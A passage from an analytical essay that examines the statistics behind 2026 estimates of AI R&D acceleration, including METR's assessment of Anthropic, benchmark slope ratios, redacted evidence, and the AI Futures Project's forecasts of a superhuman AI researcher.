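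Her January range was also too narrow for a forecast of a *measured* horizon, because it allowed less uncertainty about a future system than remained about Opus 4.6 after it was measured. The upper end of her range is 2.7 times the lower end. Opus 4.6's 95% interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, is equivalent to a 60% range whose upper end is about 3 times the lower end.

### METR's judgement on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up the development of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they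 had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. From METR's chart, Globaia estimates that AECI rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen about 29 a year since. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives METR's estimate of the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one as 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

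The later slope covers only one year, so the choice between a fixed line and a random walk matters here too. Suppose Anthropic's ratings follow a random walk with a standard deviation of 4.6 points over a year, the figure for Epoch's frontier series when it is modelled the same way. The standard error is then 4.6 points for the latest year's slope and 3.7 for the slope over the earlier 19 months. The increase of 14 points a year is 2.4 standard errors, and the interval for the ratio of the slopes widens to about 1.1 to 3.4. This still favours a speed-up but doesn't show that the rate roughly doubled. The evidence is weaker still if the analysts chose October 2025 as the dividing date because the ratings rise faster from there.

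Epoch's September table allows a rough external check. The figures below use only the first and last rating in each period. The earlier period begins with Claude 3 Opus, which held the overall record at the time.

| | Points a year, February 2024 to autumn 2025 | Points a year, autumn 2025 to June 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best system | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Best system from any company | 14.8 | 18.2 | 1.2 |

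Extending the later period to November, when Fable 5.2 scored 174, would raise the ratios to 1.9 and 1.5 if the scale hadn't changed. METR found a similar gap, but its ratio fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

Part of the gap is due to Anthropic catching up. In autumn 2025 its best system was 3.4 points behind the record on Epoch's index, and by June 2026 it held the record. A company has to improve faster than the frontier to catch up, but this source of faster growth ends once it leads. METR's other explanation is that earlier models from other companies were more closely tuned to these benchmarks. Their old ratings would be too high and later growth would look too slow, so 1.4 would be an underestimate. Choosing between the explanations requires tests that no company had trained for.

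### Models that the public cannot test

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that one could argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks adding unreleased models makes that reading harder to defend. Adding them also raises the ratio to 1.9, from Anthropic's earlier estimate of about 1.7.

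Unreleased models have no release date, so the analyst has to choose another date for them. Suppose a company normally releases a model three months after finishing it. If the chart shows public models by release date and internal ones by completion date, the newest points appear three months too early. A gain of 29 points that seemed to take 12 months would really have taken 15. That is 23 points a year, about 1.5 times the earlier pace. Using completion dates for all the models avoids this error.

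METR also considered evidence that outsiders can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

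METR could still disclose that the redactions affected its conclusions, and it took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of the company's models. That makes its judgement more credible than a company's statement about itself. But METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about them. Readers can question the ratio of 1.9 by proposing another trend or comparing it with public ratings, but they have no such way to question the hidden evidence.

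The redactions matter most for METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The slope of an index can't show what caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR also thinks other factors contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

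A precise answer would matter for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) describes this threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and thinks Anthropic has crossed it. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of two, so her conclusion depends on the rest of METR's judgement.

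### From a doubled pace to a date

Five days after METR published its report, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, used the report to revise its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that stage, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of reaching that stage before 2029.

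The forecast is the end of a chain with several links:

| Step | Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Compare Anthropic's slopes | 1.9 times as fast | Benchmark scores, the dividing date and the shape of the trend |
| Judge the overall pace | About 2 times | The slopes plus redacted evidence |
| Assign a share to AI | About 80% | A judgement about causes |
| Calculate AI's contribution | About 1.7 times | The two previous figures |
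| Project it forward | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Assumptions about how AI progress speeds up further progress |

Only the first step is mainly statistical. We get the figure of 1.7 by applying the 80% AI share to the logarithm of the speed-up, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. With the same share, the result is 1.2 if the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one and 2.4 if it is three times. If the pace is twice the old one but the AI share is 50%, the result is 1.4.

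Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs of their AI progress simulation that matched the speed-up of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of the simulation. In the matching runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The forecasts were later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

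Filtering in this way treats an uncertain estimate as if it were exact. In an invented example, 40 of 1,000 runs have a true speed-up of 1.7 and the other 960 have one of 1.2. Suppose METR would have a 60% chance of reporting a figure like the one it did if the truth were 1.7, and a 10% chance if it were 1.2. We would then expect 24 such reports from the fast runs and 96 from the slow ones, so the fast runs should get only 20% of the weight, but the filter gives them all of it. Lifland and colleagues don't rely on the filtered runs alone, and their overall forecasts are later than February. They also say the analysis of why their model missed the speed-up is highly preliminary.

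Their simpler methods give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but much of this agreement comes from shared evidence, since most of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports about itself. One extrapolates Anthropic's monthly ratings of how much of its research work AI does. Globaia lists the share of work that AI led from March to August 2026 as 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26%. A straight line through these percentages reaches 90% in about August 2027, while a straight line through their log-odds reaches it in December 2026. Work that AI leads still needs a person's approval, so even 100% on this measure wouldn't mean full automation.

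### Earlier forecasts from the same group

The group's spring forecast had changed partly for statistical reasons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. One reason for the change was that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because METR's new tasks gave a faster trend, even for systems it had already rated.

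Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of about a year. If that means 2,000 working hours, Opus 4.6's horizon of 1 hour 11 minutes in February 2026 was 10.7 doublings short. At four months each, those doublings would take until September 2029. Reaching that horizon by mid-2028 would require the doubling time to fall below four months.

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that people strongly disagree about this acceleration and that it can produce vastly different forecasts. They added two other ways of setting the requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on revenue.

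Revenue growth can also seem to accelerate when no single company is growing faster than before. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and has grown at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the total's growth rate rose towards Anthropic's.

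### Assumptions about causes

Cotra infers from the doubled pace that each Anthropic researcher may now be working about ten times as fast, a stronger conclusion than METR drew.

Capability depends on training compute and on software improvements, and METR found that compute wasn't growing faster. Software progress must therefore have more than doubled. If software used to provide a share f of the growth and now has to provide all of the extra growth, its pace must rise by a factor of

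(1 + f) / f

This is 2.5 if the share was two thirds and 3 if it was half, which matches Cotra's estimate. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Research also needs computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of each. Without more computing power, tripling output takes nine times as much labour, so her range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

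The square-root assumption strongly affects the result. It implies that a 2.5-fold increase in output takes 6.3 times as much labour. If output instead grew with labour to the power of 0.7, it would take 3.7 times as much, and with a power of 0.3, 21 times. The benchmark scores can't show which power is right. Cotra notes that her estimate fits informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up, but METR gave those polls little weight because the respondents had put little thought into their answers.

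The forecasts for 2027 depend even more on whether each speed-up in research leads to another. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But a single jump to a faster pace fits the data as well as a feedback loop does, according to an article in Scheme cited by Globaia. The article forecasts superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027 if the jump came from one larger training run and the real speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times.

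Later ratings could help to decide between a constant doubled pace and the AI Futures Project's feedback model. Globaia reports that a constant doubled pace would produce about two years' worth of earlier progress in 2027, while the feedback model gives four to five. At the earlier rate of 15 points a year on Anthropic's index, the doubled pace would add about 30 points and the feedback model 60 to 75. Random-walk jumps with a standard deviation of 4.6 points over a year would probably not hide a difference that large.

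If the pace climbed steadily from twice the earlier rate to seven times, the acceleration would take most of the year to become clear. After three months, the index would be only about 2 points above where a constant pace would have put it, a gap no larger than one standard deviation of the jumps over that period. The comparison also requires tests that the strongest systems can still fail, and METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.
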